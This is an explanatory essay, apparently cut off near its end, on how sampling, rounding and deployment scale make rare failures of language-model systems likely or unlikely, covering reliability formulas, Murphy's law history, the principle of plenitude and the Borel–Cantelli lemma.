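# Rare failures in stochastic AI systems and how to read "anything that can happen will happen"

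## What makes an AI system stochastic, and what is a rare failure?

A stochastic system behaves partly at random, so the same request can give different results. The AI systems that most people now use are stochastic because they are built on language models, which write by drawing each next piece of a word at random from a weighted list of candidates. The resulting text is varied and usually sensible, but the draws can also produce harmful or plainly wrong outputs that have a tiny chance of appearing on any one use. Over billions of uses these chances add up, a worry engineers often express as "anything that can happen will happen." The saying is sometimes almost exactly true and sometimes badly misleading. Telling which requires knowing where the randomness comes from and then doing some arithmetic.

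### How a language model draws its words

A language model works with tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary that typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the model computes one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula converts these scores into probabilities by raising the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The probabilities are therefore positive and add up to one.

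*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with a four-token vocabulary. A customer has asked for a refund, and the next token determines whether the system looks up the order, escalates the case, asks for clarification or denies the request. Softmax turns the raw scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and -1.0 into probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

A separate piece of software, the decoder, then picks the token. A greedy decoder always picks the most likely one. A sampling decoder lays the four probabilities end to end from 0 to 1 and draws a random number in that range. A number below 0.637 leads to a lookup, and a number of 0.981 or above leads to a denial. About one run in 52 therefore ends in a denial, even though the customer's message is the same in every run.

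Operators can change these probabilities without changing the model. The temperature setting divides every score by a constant before softmax, so a low temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, and a high one gives unlikely tokens a better chance. In the toy case, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the probability of a denial from about 0.0008 to 0.079, roughly a hundredfold. Many services also discard the least likely tokens before the draw. The probability of a failure therefore depends on both the model and its settings.

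After each draw, the decoder adds the token to the text and the model scores the whole vocabulary again. The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 9.5 × 10^93 possible sequences of just 20 tokens, so nearly every particular long answer, good or bad, is extremely unlikely. An answer's low probability therefore doesn't mean that anything is wrong with it. For safety, the total probability of all the outputs that count as a given failure matters more. Dorman and colleagues study rare events in this way, by choosing a measurable property of the whole text, such as how hard it is to read, and estimating how often it takes extreme values.

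### From text to action

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running commands or sending messages. The software around the model combines the user's goal, the history so far, any retrieved documents and a list of tools into one long text, which the model continues. A parser reads the continuation as an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes into the text for the next round.

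A different draw often changes only the wording of a chat reply, but a few different tokens can change what an agent does. In Hydari and Iqbal's example, an agent's database query selects customers with the status "active" in one run and those with the status "active" or "pending" in the next. The two queries are nearly identical, but they return different sets of customers, and every later step of the task starts from those results.

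### Where the variation comes from

Sampling is the obvious source of variation and the easiest to control. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose starting value, the seed, determines every draw. If the seed, input and arithmetic are the same, a sampling decoder produces exactly the same output.

The arithmetic is less dependable because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch, which depends on traffic, changes that order. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). The team sent the model Qwen3-235B the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the temperature at zero so that the decoder never sampled, and got 80 different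 answers. All 1,000 agreed for the first 102 tokens; then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the team rewrote the arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a benchmark workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. Serving software has begun to adopt such routines, according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026).

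Rounding probably contributes little to rare failures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across chips and batch sizes and found significant shifts for probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible shifts near 0 or 1. However, it compared absolute shifts, so a token whose probability rose from one in a million to two in a million would hardly show up.

Faults in the serving software can change outputs far more. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a configuration error at the company that occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. As a result, some users who wrote in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the reply.

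The environment outside the model changes too. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) lists web pages that differ between runs, sites that show different versions to different visitors, and systems that limit or block automated traffic. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these influences by running agents three times on each task in a desktop-computer benchmark. Cosmetic changes to the screen cut the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed all three times from 61% to 56%. A model that always takes its most likely path will repeat bad paths as well as good ones. Among smaller models, removing both sampling and batch effects raised OpenCUA's share from 12.5% to 18% but lowered the share for a version of Qwen from 22% to 17%.

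When an AI agent repeats a task, both its steps and its results can vary. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office-software tasks, the same agent earned 19 of 28 points on one run of a task and none on another, although the testers had reset the software to an identical state before each run. *Agency is the New Resilience*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, accepts that agents are nondeterministic but argues that the word alone risks making them sound random, because in practice only the route varies and the agent still reaches its goal. That is a fair description of an agent that tries a second tool after the first one breaks, but the SaaS-Bench runs show that it doesn't hold as a general rule.

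### Prompts that always fail

Users are the remaining source of variation, and they complicate the idea of a random failure the most. Reliability engineers have long separated random failures, such as a part that wears out at an unpredictable moment, from systematic failures, which come from a design fault and recur whenever the same circumstances do. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls this distinction very misleading. A faulty program may fail every time it gets a certain input, but nobody knows when the next such input will arrive, so the failures still come at unpredictable times and engineers need probabilities to describe them. Butler and Finelli reason the same way in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper. They treat software as right or wrong on each input and place the randomness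 in the stream of inputs.

A model's overall failure probability is the average of its chances of failing on each prompt (the prompt's elicitation probability), weighted by each prompt's share of the traffic. A model with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on every prompt therefore has the same overall failure probability as a model that always fails on certain prompts, which make up one in a million of those it receives, and never fails on the rest. Someone who only counts failures cannot tell the two models apart.

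Resending a failed prompt will almost always avoid the failure in the first model and never in the second. Changing the users doesn't affect the first model's failure rate, but the second's depends entirely on who is asking and could rise a thousandfold in a new market. Littlewood says more generally that a reliability figure describes a product in a particular environment, and that engineers cannot yet convert a figure for one environment into a figure for another.

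Real agents show both kinds of failure. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran an agent built on GPT-5 ten times per task, it succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks and all ten times on about 36%. It therefore failed every time on roughly 22% of tasks, which looks systematic, and its results varied from run to run on the remaining 42% or so.

### Failure, trial, exposure, independence, hazard rate

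A failure is an outcome that breaks a requirement someone wrote down beforehand. The requirement should concern what happened in the world. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", where the outcome to check is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

A trial is one occasion when a failure could occur, such as an answer, an action or a task. The failure probability, p, is the chance that a given kind of failure occurs on one trial, and the exposure, n, is the number of trials over a stated period. Both must refer to the same kind of trial. If a task takes 200 actions, a failure probability of one in a million per action is different from one in a million per task.

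Even very rare faults can matter when a system gets enough use. Littlewood cites data on large IBM systems in which about a third of the software faults would each occur about once in 5,000 years at a single installation. Across 5,000 installations, each of those faults would occur about once a year.

Trials are independent when the outcome of one does not change the chances for another. In general, only then can you multiply the separate chances of two outcomes to get the chance that both happen. Deployed systems can break this condition in ordinary ways. One fault described in Anthropic's postmortem sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. The routing was "sticky", meaning that a user's follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so someone who had just received one bad response had a much higher chance than 0.8% of receiving another.

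The hazard rate is the chance of failing at the next step, given no failure so far. If trials are independent and all have the same p, the hazard rate is p at every step, and a system that has run cleanly for a year is as likely to fail on its next use as on its first. If the hazard rate changes, the chance of getting through n steps without a failure is the product (1 - h1)(1 - h2)...(1 - hn), where h1 is the hazard rate at the first step and so on. The routing fault is an example of a changing hazard rate. A routine adjustment to how servers shared the load raised the affected share from 0.8% to 16% in the worst hour.

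### Possible, probable and certain

An event is possible on a trial if its probability is above zero. It is probable over a given number of trials if it is more likely than not to occur at least once. It is certain only if its probability is one. Anyone who says "it can happen, so it will" is treating a possible event as a certain one.

If a failure has probability p on one trial, the chance of no failure on that trial is 1 - p. If the trials are independent and alike, the chance of no failure on any of n trials is (1 - p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 - p)^n. The only alternative to no failures is at least one, so

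chance of at least one failure = 1 - (1 - p)^n.

When p is small and n is large, this is very nearly 1 - e^(-np), the form that Butler and Finelli use for software that processes a steady stream of inputs. The expected number of failures in n trials is np, because each trial contributes p on average.

If a service is used a million times a day and each use has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the expected number of failures is one per day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1 - 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 63%. The average is still one per day because some days have more than one failure. About 37% of days have none, 37% have exactly one, 18% have two and 8% have three or more.

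| Uses | Expected failures (np) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 million (one day) | 1 | 63% |
| 3 million (three days) | 3 | 95% |
| 7 million (one week) | 7 | 99.9% |

Over a 30-day month, the chance of no failure is about one in ten trillion. That chance stays above zero for any finite number of uses, but no operator should count on a month without failures.

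The 63% figure assumes that failures are independent, but the expected number of failures is the same without that assumption. Suppose failures come in bursts of ten, with one burst every ten days on average. The service still averages one failure a day, but only about one day in ten has any failures, and those days have at least ten.

The top row of the table matters most for anyone who tests a system before release. A test of a thousand prompts has one chance in a thousand of showing this failure, but the public will probably encounter it on the first day. Dorman and colleagues describe the same gap for language models generally, where events almost impossible to observe in testing occur with non-negligible frequency after release. A rare failure, in the sense that concerns engineers, is one whose p is small enough for ordinary testing to miss it but whose exposure is large enough that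 np is not small.

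## When is it true that anything that can happen will happen?

The formula 1 - (1 - p)^n gives the chance of at least one failure in n independent trials that each fail with probability p. The saying "anything that can happen will happen" leaves out both p and n, and people mean different things by it. Engineers use it as advice to prepare for every fault they can think of. Some philosophers have held it as a general truth about possibility. Mathematicians have proved a version of it for random trials that never stop. It helps to keep these meanings separate, because the advice can be sound even if the philosophical claim is false, and the theorem may not help anyone plan for next year.

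### Murphy's law as design advice

The engineers' version is Murphy's law, which most people know as "anything that can go wrong will go wrong." The usual story of its origin begins in 1949 at Muroc, the Californian air base now called Edwards. John Paul Stapp, a US Air Force doctor, was studying how much deceleration a human body can survive. His team strapped dummies, chimpanzees and Stapp himself to a rocket sled that stopped very suddenly. Captain Edward A. Murphy Jr., an engineer from another base, brought strain gauges to measure the force on the rider from the bending of the harness clamps. The team fitted them and fired the sled with a chimpanzee aboard, but the gauges read zero throughout.

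In *The Fastest Man on Earth*, Spark interviewed George Nichols, the project manager, about what had gone wrong. Each gauge could be wired to measure bending, or to cancel the bending signal and measure tension in the strap, which was no use for the purpose. Someone had wired all four the second way. Nichols recalled that Murphy blamed his assistant and said that if the man had any way of making a mistake, he would. The team disliked this and turned it into a law at Murphy's expense: "If it can happen, it will happen."

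Other accounts differ. Dana Kilanowski, a researcher who interviewed Stapp, told Spark that she thought Stapp had coined the phrase. Murphy's son credited his father in a 1999 letter, which the Los Angeles Times printed as *Murphy's Law*, and described the fault as sensors connected to switch off when they should have switched on. Nobody has found the name in print before the 1950s, but the idea is older. According to *Murphy's Law*, an article on the word-history site Wordorigins, a boat owner writing in the magazine *Country Life* in 1929 had the water pump overhauled before every attempt to start the engine, assuming that "what can go wrong will do so".

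Stapp made the phrase famous by treating it as a planning rule. When someone at a press conference asked how the sled tests had avoided any deaths, he credited Murphy's law. He explained that his team forced itself to "think through all possible things that could go wrong before doing a test" and then acted to counter them. Wroten, an officer of the squadron that runs the Air Force's sled track today, tells this story in *Murphy lives here* and adds that the team went seven years without a death or a serious injury. Nobody died, but Kilanowski and Nichols remembered cracked ribs, concussions and a twice-broken wrist, mostly Stapp's own, so the claim about serious injuries holds only if these don't count as serious.

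When used as a planning rule, the law is an instruction, so it is neither true nor false. It is worth following when a precaution takes little time or money, the damage would be great and nobody knows how likely the fault is. Nichols, for instance, used it to look for single parts whose failure would stop the whole system.

Some wordings come closer to a factual claim. A 1955 bulletin for aviation mechanics warned that if a mechanic can install an aircraft part incorrectly, someone will. This is believable because mechanics install so many parts. If one installation in 1,000 goes wrong, 10,000 installations will produce about ten mistakes. The claim depends on the number of installations, and the popular wording doesn't mention the number of attempts.

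### The principle of plenitude

Philosophers have defended the saying as a truth about what "possible" means. The historian of ideas Arthur Lovejoy named this view the principle of plenitude in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936). Hintikka's *Kant on "The Great Chain of Being"* gives a crude version, that everything possible happens in the long run, and a more guarded one, that no possibility can remain unfulfilled through an infinity of time. The guarded version implies that whatever never happens was always impossible.

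The principle is true by definition if "possible" means "the case at least sometimes". Many ancient thinkers leaned towards this definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Modality* (1999). For them, the necessary was what is always the case, and the impossible was what is never the case.

The Greek logician Diodorus Cronus, who died in about 284 BCE, argued for a similar view, that nothing is possible unless it either is true or will be true. He used two premises that a follower of Aristotle would have accepted. The first is that every truth about the past is necessary, because nobody can change it now, and the second is that nothing impossible follows from something possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diodorus Cronus* reconstructs his reasoning with the case of an adult who never trained in gymnastics as a child. Competing in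 the Olympics would require that training, and it is now impossible for this person to have had it, so it is impossible for this person ever to compete. Other ancient logicians rejected one of his premises instead of accepting his conclusion.

If Diodorus is right, "it can happen, so it will" is a valid inference about anything that is not already happening. But the inference is useless, because nobody could establish that a failure can happen without first knowing that it does or will. An engineer who calls a failure possible means something weaker, usually that its probability on a trial is above zero, and such a failure may never occur.

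Many philosophers have thought that some possibilities never come about. Aristotle, whom Hintikka counts as a supporter of the principle, had trouble fitting single events into it. One of his examples is a cloak that could be cut up but wears out first. Augustine held that God could have made other worlds but chose this one. Leibniz rejected the principle outright. Kant wrote in 1755 that matter would realise every possibility in the course of eternity. He had given this up by 1770, then accepted it again in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, but only for things that humans could experience.

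Hintikka explains such changes by treating the principle as a claim that two lists match, the things that could happen and the things that do. The more possibilities a thinker recognises, the harder it is to believe that the lists match. He therefore thinks Lovejoy's name for the principle, "plenitude", is misleading, because it suggests a world rich in events, when the lists would match just as well if there were very few possibilities. The same reasoning applies to any list of AI failures. An inventive team can keep adding to its list without limit, and each addition makes it less plausible that every failure on it will occur.

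The cloak example also shows the difference between one event and a kind of event. A particular cloak may never be cut up, but some cloaks are, because there are many of them. The principle is more believable for kinds of event that have many chances to happen, and mathematicians have worked out how many chances are enough.

### Coin tosses and infinite monkeys

In 1866 the British mathematician Augustus De Morgan added the missing condition to the saying when he wrote that "whatever can happen will happen if we make trials enough". *A Budget of Paradoxes*, which Project Gutenberg reproduces, gives the coin-toss results behind the remark. The French naturalist Buffon and three of De Morgan's correspondents each tossed a coin until it came up heads and did this 2,048 times, for a total of 8,192 sets of tosses. A run of exactly eight tails before the first head has one chance in 512, so theory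 predicts 16 of them, and the experimenters got 17. A run of exactly 15 tails has one chance in 65,536, so 8,192 sets would produce only an eighth of one on average, but the experimenters got two.

The infinite monkey theorem takes De Morgan's condition to its limit. The French mathematician Émile Borel used the image of typing monkeys in 1913. In the modern version, a monkey types at random forever, and every key is equally likely at every press, whatever the monkey has typed before. The monkey will almost surely type any given finite text infinitely many times.

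The chance that six random presses on a typewriter with 50 keys spell "banana" is (1/50)^6, or one in 15.625 billion. The chance of at least one "banana" is 0.006% after a million blocks of six presses, 47% after 10 billion and 99.8% after 100 billion, and it approaches 100% as the typing continues.

"Almost surely" means with probability one, which is slightly weaker than "necessarily". A monkey typing at random could press G for ever, but the chance of an unbroken run of Gs shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, so an endless run has probability zero.

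Knowing that an event is almost sure also doesn't tell us when it will happen. If the monkey types a million blocks a second, it takes a little over four hours on average to type "banana" and nearly eight million years to type a particular text of 12 characters. *Hamlet* has about 130,000 letters, and even with only 26 keys and no punctuation, the chance of typing it on a given attempt is one in 3.4 × 10^183,946. The physicists Charles Kittel and Herbert Kroemer concluded in their thermodynamics textbook that the probability of *Hamlet* is zero "in any operational sense of an event". The theorem applies equally to all three texts, but only "banana" would turn up in practice.

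### The Borel–Cantelli lemma

The monkey's chance of success is the same in every block, but the chance of failure in a real system changes as people repair it, extend it and use it in new ways. The Borel–Cantelli lemma, which Borel and the Italian mathematician Francesco Paolo Cantelli established in the early twentieth century, covers chances that change from trial to trial. Its two halves concern an endless series of trials, where p1 is the chance of failure on the first trial, p2 is the chance on the second, and so on.

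- If the chances p1 + p2 + p3 + ... add up to a finite total, then with probability one only finitely many failures ever occur. The trials need not be independent.
- If the chances add up to more than any finite number, and the trials are independent, then with probability one infinitely many failures occur.

The first half follows from the fact that the chance of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate chances. The chance of at least one failure after trial N is therefore at most the sum of the chances of failure on each later trial. If the sum over all trials is finite, this remainder shrinks to zero as N grows, so the chance that failures go on forever is zero.

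In the independent case, the chance of no failure from any trial N through a later trial M is the product (1 - pN) × ... × (1 - pM). For any number x between 0 and 1, 1 - x is at most e^(-x), so the product is at most e^(-(pN + ... + pM)). The sum in the exponent grows without limit as M increases, so this bound falls to zero, and a failure at or after trial N has probability 1. Since this is true for every N, infinitely many failures occur with probability 1.

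The monkey theorem follows because the same positive chance, added to itself forever, exceeds any finite number. The chance can also vary, and it is enough that it never falls below some fixed positive value, however tiny.

The proof for independent trials assumes that the chance of the event does not shrink too fast, that the trials never stop, and that no shared cause links them. Deployed systems can violate any of these conditions, and simple examples show how much each one matters.

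### When the chance shrinks

Systems often become safer with use, because people learn from what goes wrong. Wordorigins quotes the stage magician David Devant as writing that a conjurer doesn't thoroughly know a trick until everything that can go wrong with it has gone wrong.

Suppose a system's hazard rate is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. The chance of no failure is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 and so on. Each factor has the form 1 - 1/k², which equals (k - 1)(k + 1)/k², so nearly everything in the product cancels. This leaves (k + 1)/(2k), where k² is the last denominator, which approaches 1/2 as the number of steps grows. The system therefore has an even chance of never failing, although it can fail at every step and runs forever.

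Suppose the rates are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of no failure is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which equals 1/k, where k is the last denominator. This falls to zero as k grows, so failure is certain.

| Steps taken | No failure yet: rates 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... | No failure yet: rates 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% |
| 9 | 55% | 10% |
| 99 | 50.5% | 1% |
| 999 | 50.05% | 0.1% |

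Both sets of rates shrink towards zero, but the first adds up to about 0.645 and the second adds up to infinity. As in the lemma, the total matters. These calculations do not assume independence, because a hazard rate already takes the past into account. The French mathematician Paul Lévy generalised the lemma in the same way. If we recalculate each chance given everything that has happened so far, then with probability 1, failures go on for ever exactly when the recalculated chances add up to infinity.

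Failure can be certain even when the average time to failure is infinite. Suppose the chance of failure is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second, 1/4 at the third and so on. Half of all systems fail at the first step, but the survivors become less and less likely to fail at each step. The average time to failure is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., which grows without limit.

No finite record can show whether a system is certain to fail eventually, because that depends on steps that have not happened yet. For example, a system's hazard rate might fall as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on for a million steps, then stay at one in a trillion forever because one obscure fault escapes every repair. That system is certain to fail, but if it survives the first million steps, it will take about another trillion, on average, to do so. For any period an operator plans for, the sum of the hazard rates over that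 period is a better guide than the infinite sum, because the chance of a failure during the period can never exceed it.

### When the process ends early

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing its customer's data each day. If it runs forever, it will almost surely lose the data, after 10,000 days (about 27 years) on average. Now suppose the customer also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of retiring the agent each day. Retirement is then ten times as likely as data loss to happen first, so the chance that the agent loses the data before it is retired is 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.001), or about 9%.

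Aristotle's cloak can wear out before anyone cuts it up, just as the agent can be retired before it loses the data. The first half of the Borel–Cantelli lemma also applies. The agent can lose the data on a given day only if it is still running then, and the chance that it is still running falls by about 0.11% a day. The chances of a loss on day one, day two and so on therefore add up to a finite total, which is again one in eleven.

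Retiring the agent does not make it safer while it runs, and its daily risk of losing data is still 1 in 10,000. If a company has 100 such agents working for separate customers, and their losses are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses data before retirement is about 99.99%. A single customer who replaces each retired agent with another that has the same fault is also certain to lose data eventually, because the daily risk never ends. The 9% figure is right only if the data are no longer at risk after the agent is retired.

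### When failures share a cause

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each of which takes 200 actions a day for a year. Together they take 730 million actions. If one action in 100 million fails on average, the company should expect 7.3 failures in the year. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 - e^(-7.3), or 99.9%.

If the average stays the same but the failures come in batches of 1,000, as they might if a faulty update reached many agents at once, then 7.3 failures a year means an average of 0.0073 batches a year. The chance of at least one failure in a year drops to about 0.7%, and ten years would pass without a failure about 93% of the time. Which pattern is worse depends on the harm. A company might cope with seven scattered mistakes a year but go bankrupt after a thousand in one afternoon.

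Batches delay the first failure, but if they are independent of one another, one will almost surely arrive eventually, after 137 years on average. Eventual failure may not be certain if it depends on a cause that is fixed for all trials. Suppose a design choice gives a model an even chance of containing a flaw. A model with the flaw fails on one trial in 1,000, and a model without it never fails in this way. Before anyone knows whether the model has the flaw, the chance of failure on each trial is one in 2,000, and those chances add up to infinity over unlimited trials. Yet the chance that the model ever fails is only one half. The second half of the lemma does not apply because the trials are not independent, since every outcome depends on whether the model has the flaw.

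Any stated risk can be ambiguous in this way. "A 1% chance of failure" might mean that a system fails in one use out of a hundred, in which case it will very likely fail within a few hundred uses. It might instead mean that there is a 1% chance that the system is of a kind that fails, in which case the chance of failure stays at or below 1% however much the system is used.

The second half of the lemma holds even with some dependence between trials. It is enough for every pair of trials to be independent, even if larger groups are not, or for the trials to meet certain weaker limits on how strongly they are linked. None of these conditions holds when a single cause lies behind all the trials.

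The wiring mistakes in Murphy's gauges probably had a shared cause. If the assistant had chosen at random between the two ways to wire each gauge, he would have got all four wrong only one time in 16. Nichols suspected that Murphy had designed the gauges wrongly or drawn an unclear wiring diagram, either of which would explain four identical mistakes. Backup safeguards can likewise fail together if they share a weakness.

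### Systems that return and systems that wander off

Some processes are easier to picture as movement between states than as a series of trials. For these, the question is whether the system will ever reach a bad state, or return to it.

If a system has a finite list of states and fixed chances of moving between them, and can get from every state to every other, perhaps in several moves, then with probability 1 it will visit every state infinitely often. Because the list is finite, for any target state there is some number of moves m within which the system has at least a chance c > 0 of reaching the target, wherever it starts. The chance of missing the target through k successive stretches of m moves is therefore at most (1 - c)^k, which approaches zero as k grows.

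A simple example is a server that can change state once an hour. When it is working normally, it has a 1% chance of becoming overloaded in the next hour. An overloaded server goes back to normal 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, and a crashed server always restarts. This server will keep crashing forever, on average once every 1,011 hours, or about six weeks. If its owner adds a permanent shutdown, a crash is no longer guaranteed, because the server might shut down before it ever crashes. Irreversible damage, such as the deletion of the only copy of a file, has the same effect, because the system can no longer reach any other state.

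The guarantee can fail when a system has infinitely many states, even if every state remains reachable. For example, a walker on an infinite three-dimensional grid who takes each step in a random direction along the grid can always get back to the starting point by some route. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a random walker on a line or a flat grid will almost surely return to the start, but that one in three dimensions may never return. The chance of ever returning in three dimensions is about 34%.

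The difference comes from how quickly the chance of being at the starting point falls. After n steps, it is roughly proportional to 1/√n on a line, 1/n on a flat grid and 1/n^1.5 in three dimensions. Summed over all n, the first two give infinity and the third gives a finite total, so by the first half of the lemma a walker in three dimensions returns only finitely many times. On a line or a flat grid, the walk starts afresh at each return, so the expected number of returns can be infinite only if every return is certain. The argument for finite systems fails in three dimensions because the walker can be any distance from home and its chance of getting back shrinks with distance, so there is no smallest chance c.

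A computer is a finite system, but one megabyte of memory has more than 10^2,500,000 possible states, so a guarantee that the system will eventually return to each of them has no practical use. The chances also change over time as companies update the software, files pile up and new people start using the system. Over any period that matters to an operator, an agent may therefore behave more like the walker in three dimensions, moving through situations where some failure was possible and never returning to them.

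### From "can" to "will"

Logicians treat the step from "it can happen" to "it will happen" as a fallacy, which they call the appeal to probability. The agent with a 9% chance of ever losing its customer's data is a counterexample, because it could lose the data but probably never will. Information about the number of trials, how the chance changes, when the process ends and how the trials are linked could justify the step.

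The word "anything" can also lead people to confuse the chance that some failure will occur with the chance that each one will. If a service can fail in 1,000 independent ways, each with a 0.1% chance of occurring in a given year, the chance that at least one occurs that year is about 63%, but the chance of any particular one is still 0.1%. It is therefore reasonable to forecast that something will go wrong that year, but a forecast that a particular failure will occur is almost certainly false.

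People also mistakenly expect a possible event to happen soon because it has not happened for a long time. De Morgan describes an 1830 almanac that listed every draw of the French lottery since 1758 for players who believed this. He points out that after five reds in a row at the gambling tables, red comes up again as often as black. Similarly, a failure with a constant hazard rate will almost surely happen over unlimited future trials, but a long run without one does not make it more likely on the next trial.

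### Littlewood's law and truly large numbers

No service has unlimited trials, but many have a great many. Under the informal law of truly large numbers, events that would be astonishing on any one trial become likely in a large enough sample. If trials are independent and each has the same failure probability p, the chance of at least one failure can be calculated exactly. It reaches 50% after about 0.69/p trials, 95% after about 3/p and 99% after about 4.6/p. In a service with ten million uses a day, a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per use has about a 50% chance of having occurred after 69 days and a 95% chance after 300.

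The best-known illustration is Littlewood's law of miracles, which the physicist Freeman Dyson formulated in a 2004 book review. It is named after the Cambridge mathematician John Edensor Littlewood, not the Littlewood who wrote about software reliability. Dyson defined a miracle as an event that has special importance when it occurs and a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. He assumed that people are alert for about eight hours a day and see or hear roughly one event every second. That makes 28,800 events a day and a million in about 35 days, so everyone should expect about one miracle a month.

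Dyson's figure is a playful estimate. Successive seconds of a person's life are not independent trials, and people tend to decide that an event was important after they have seen it, so they can count as many miracles as they like. Littlewood himself warned, in a 1953 collection of essays, that people tend to exaggerate how improbable things are. He wrote that he would have been surprised if his atheist colleague G. H. Hardy had joined a Christian group, but that he wouldn't have put the odds against it at a million to one, because mathematicians sometimes go mad and a mad Hardy might well have joined. A cause left out of a calculation can contribute more to an event's probability than all the causes included.

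Programmers make the same argument from scale. In *Release It!*, a book about running software in production, Michael Nygard calculates that a small service with ten million requests a day has 10.95 billion chances to go wrong in three years. He compares this with the 400 billion stars in the Milky Way and jokes that "astronomically unlikely coincidences happen all the time." But that many requests make only some unlikely faults probable. Over the three years, a fault with one chance in ten billion per request has about a 67% chance of appearing, while one with one chance in 400 billion has less than a 3% chance. The monkey's 12-character text, at one chance in 2.4 × 10^20, would almost certainly not appear.

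Large numbers also help explain why Murphy's law feels true even where it is false. The biologist Richard Dawkins describes film crews who complain that aircraft always fly over during a take. Aircraft fly over all the time, but the crew notices only the ones that spoil a recording. The statistician David Hand similarly argues that many opportunities produce occasional mishaps, and that people remember those and forget the uneventful days. De Morgan saw the same selection in the lottery of 1821, when the organisers widely advertised one player's win of 131,350 francs, while "of the multitudes who lost nothing was said."

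The same selection affects what people learn about AI systems from strange answers that spread online. One screenshot shows that a failure is possible, but if enough people use the model, it is equally compatible with a failure rate of one in a hundred uses and one in a billion.

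## Is every output of a language model possible, and can someone find it on purpose?

The softmax formula gives every token in the vocabulary a probability above zero at every step, so in theory a language model can produce any text in response to any prompt. A screenshot showing that a model can produce a strange answer is therefore less informative than it seems. In practice, software rules out a great many texts, and most of the rest are too unlikely ever to appear by accident. But the failure probability averaged over ordinary users is a poor measure of what someone can achieve by deliberately looking for a harmful output.

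### Why softmax never gives a zero

Each token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, which is positive for any finite score. Training can lower a token's score, but only by a finite amount. A token that scores 20 points below the highest-scoring token has a probability of at most about 2 × 10^-9, and one 50 points below has at most about 2 × 10^-22.

The same reasoning sets a minimum probability for whole answers. If no token ever scores more than 20 points below the top token, and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, each token's probability is at least e^-20 / 50,000, or about 4 × 10^-14. Any particular answer of 20 tokens has a probability of at least 2 × 10^-268. Someone who sent the same prompt forever would almost surely receive that answer, but if its probability is near the minimum, it is as unreachable in practice as the monkey's *Hamlet*.

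### What makes an output impossible in practice

Computers store numbers with limited precision, and a probability too small for the format becomes exactly zero. In the common 32-bit format, this happens to a token that scores about 104 points below the highest-scoring token. In a 16-bit format, a gap of 18 points is enough.

The random draw also has limited precision. Suppose the generator can return only 16.8 million evenly spaced values between 0 and 1. The interval for a token with a one-in-a-trillion probability will usually fall between two of these values, so the decoder can never pick that token. If the interval does cover one of the values, the decoder will pick the token about 60,000 times too often. The seed also limits the possible outputs. A 64-bit seed has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible values, so if nothing else varies, one prompt has at most that many answers, out of 9.5 × 10^93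 possible sequences of 20 tokens. Nearly every text is therefore impossible as an answer to any single prompt. But nobody knows in advance which texts remain possible, and the set differs from prompt to prompt.

Truncation discards unlikely tokens before the draw by setting their probability to zero (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023, *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*). One common rule, top-p, keeps the most likely tokens until their total reaches a chosen level, such as 95%. In Hydari and Iqbal's refund example, the lookup, the escalation and the request for clarification add up to 98.1%, so top-p at 95% discards the denial, which had a 1.9% chance, and no seed can produce it from that prompt.

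Truncation removes unlikely tokens, whether or not they are harmful. Models tend to give too much probability to tokens that would never occur in real writing. Finlayson and colleagues proved that a high enough threshold removes all of these tokens, along with some good ones, if the model never underestimates a token's true probability by more than a known factor. But a dangerous instruction in fluent English may consist entirely of likely tokens. The decoder also recomputes the list of allowed tokens at every step, so a token it discards after one prompt may be the most likely one after another.

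Always taking the most likely token is the extreme form of truncation. Each prompt then has a single answer, apart from small rounding effects, and a token can appear only if it ranks first for some prompt. Some tokens cannot rank first for any prompt. At its last step, a language model represents the text so far as a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers, and it has a list of weights of the same length for each token. It scores each token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. If a token's weights are an average of other tokens' weights, its score is the same average of their scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. Such a token never ranks first, even though its probability is always positive.

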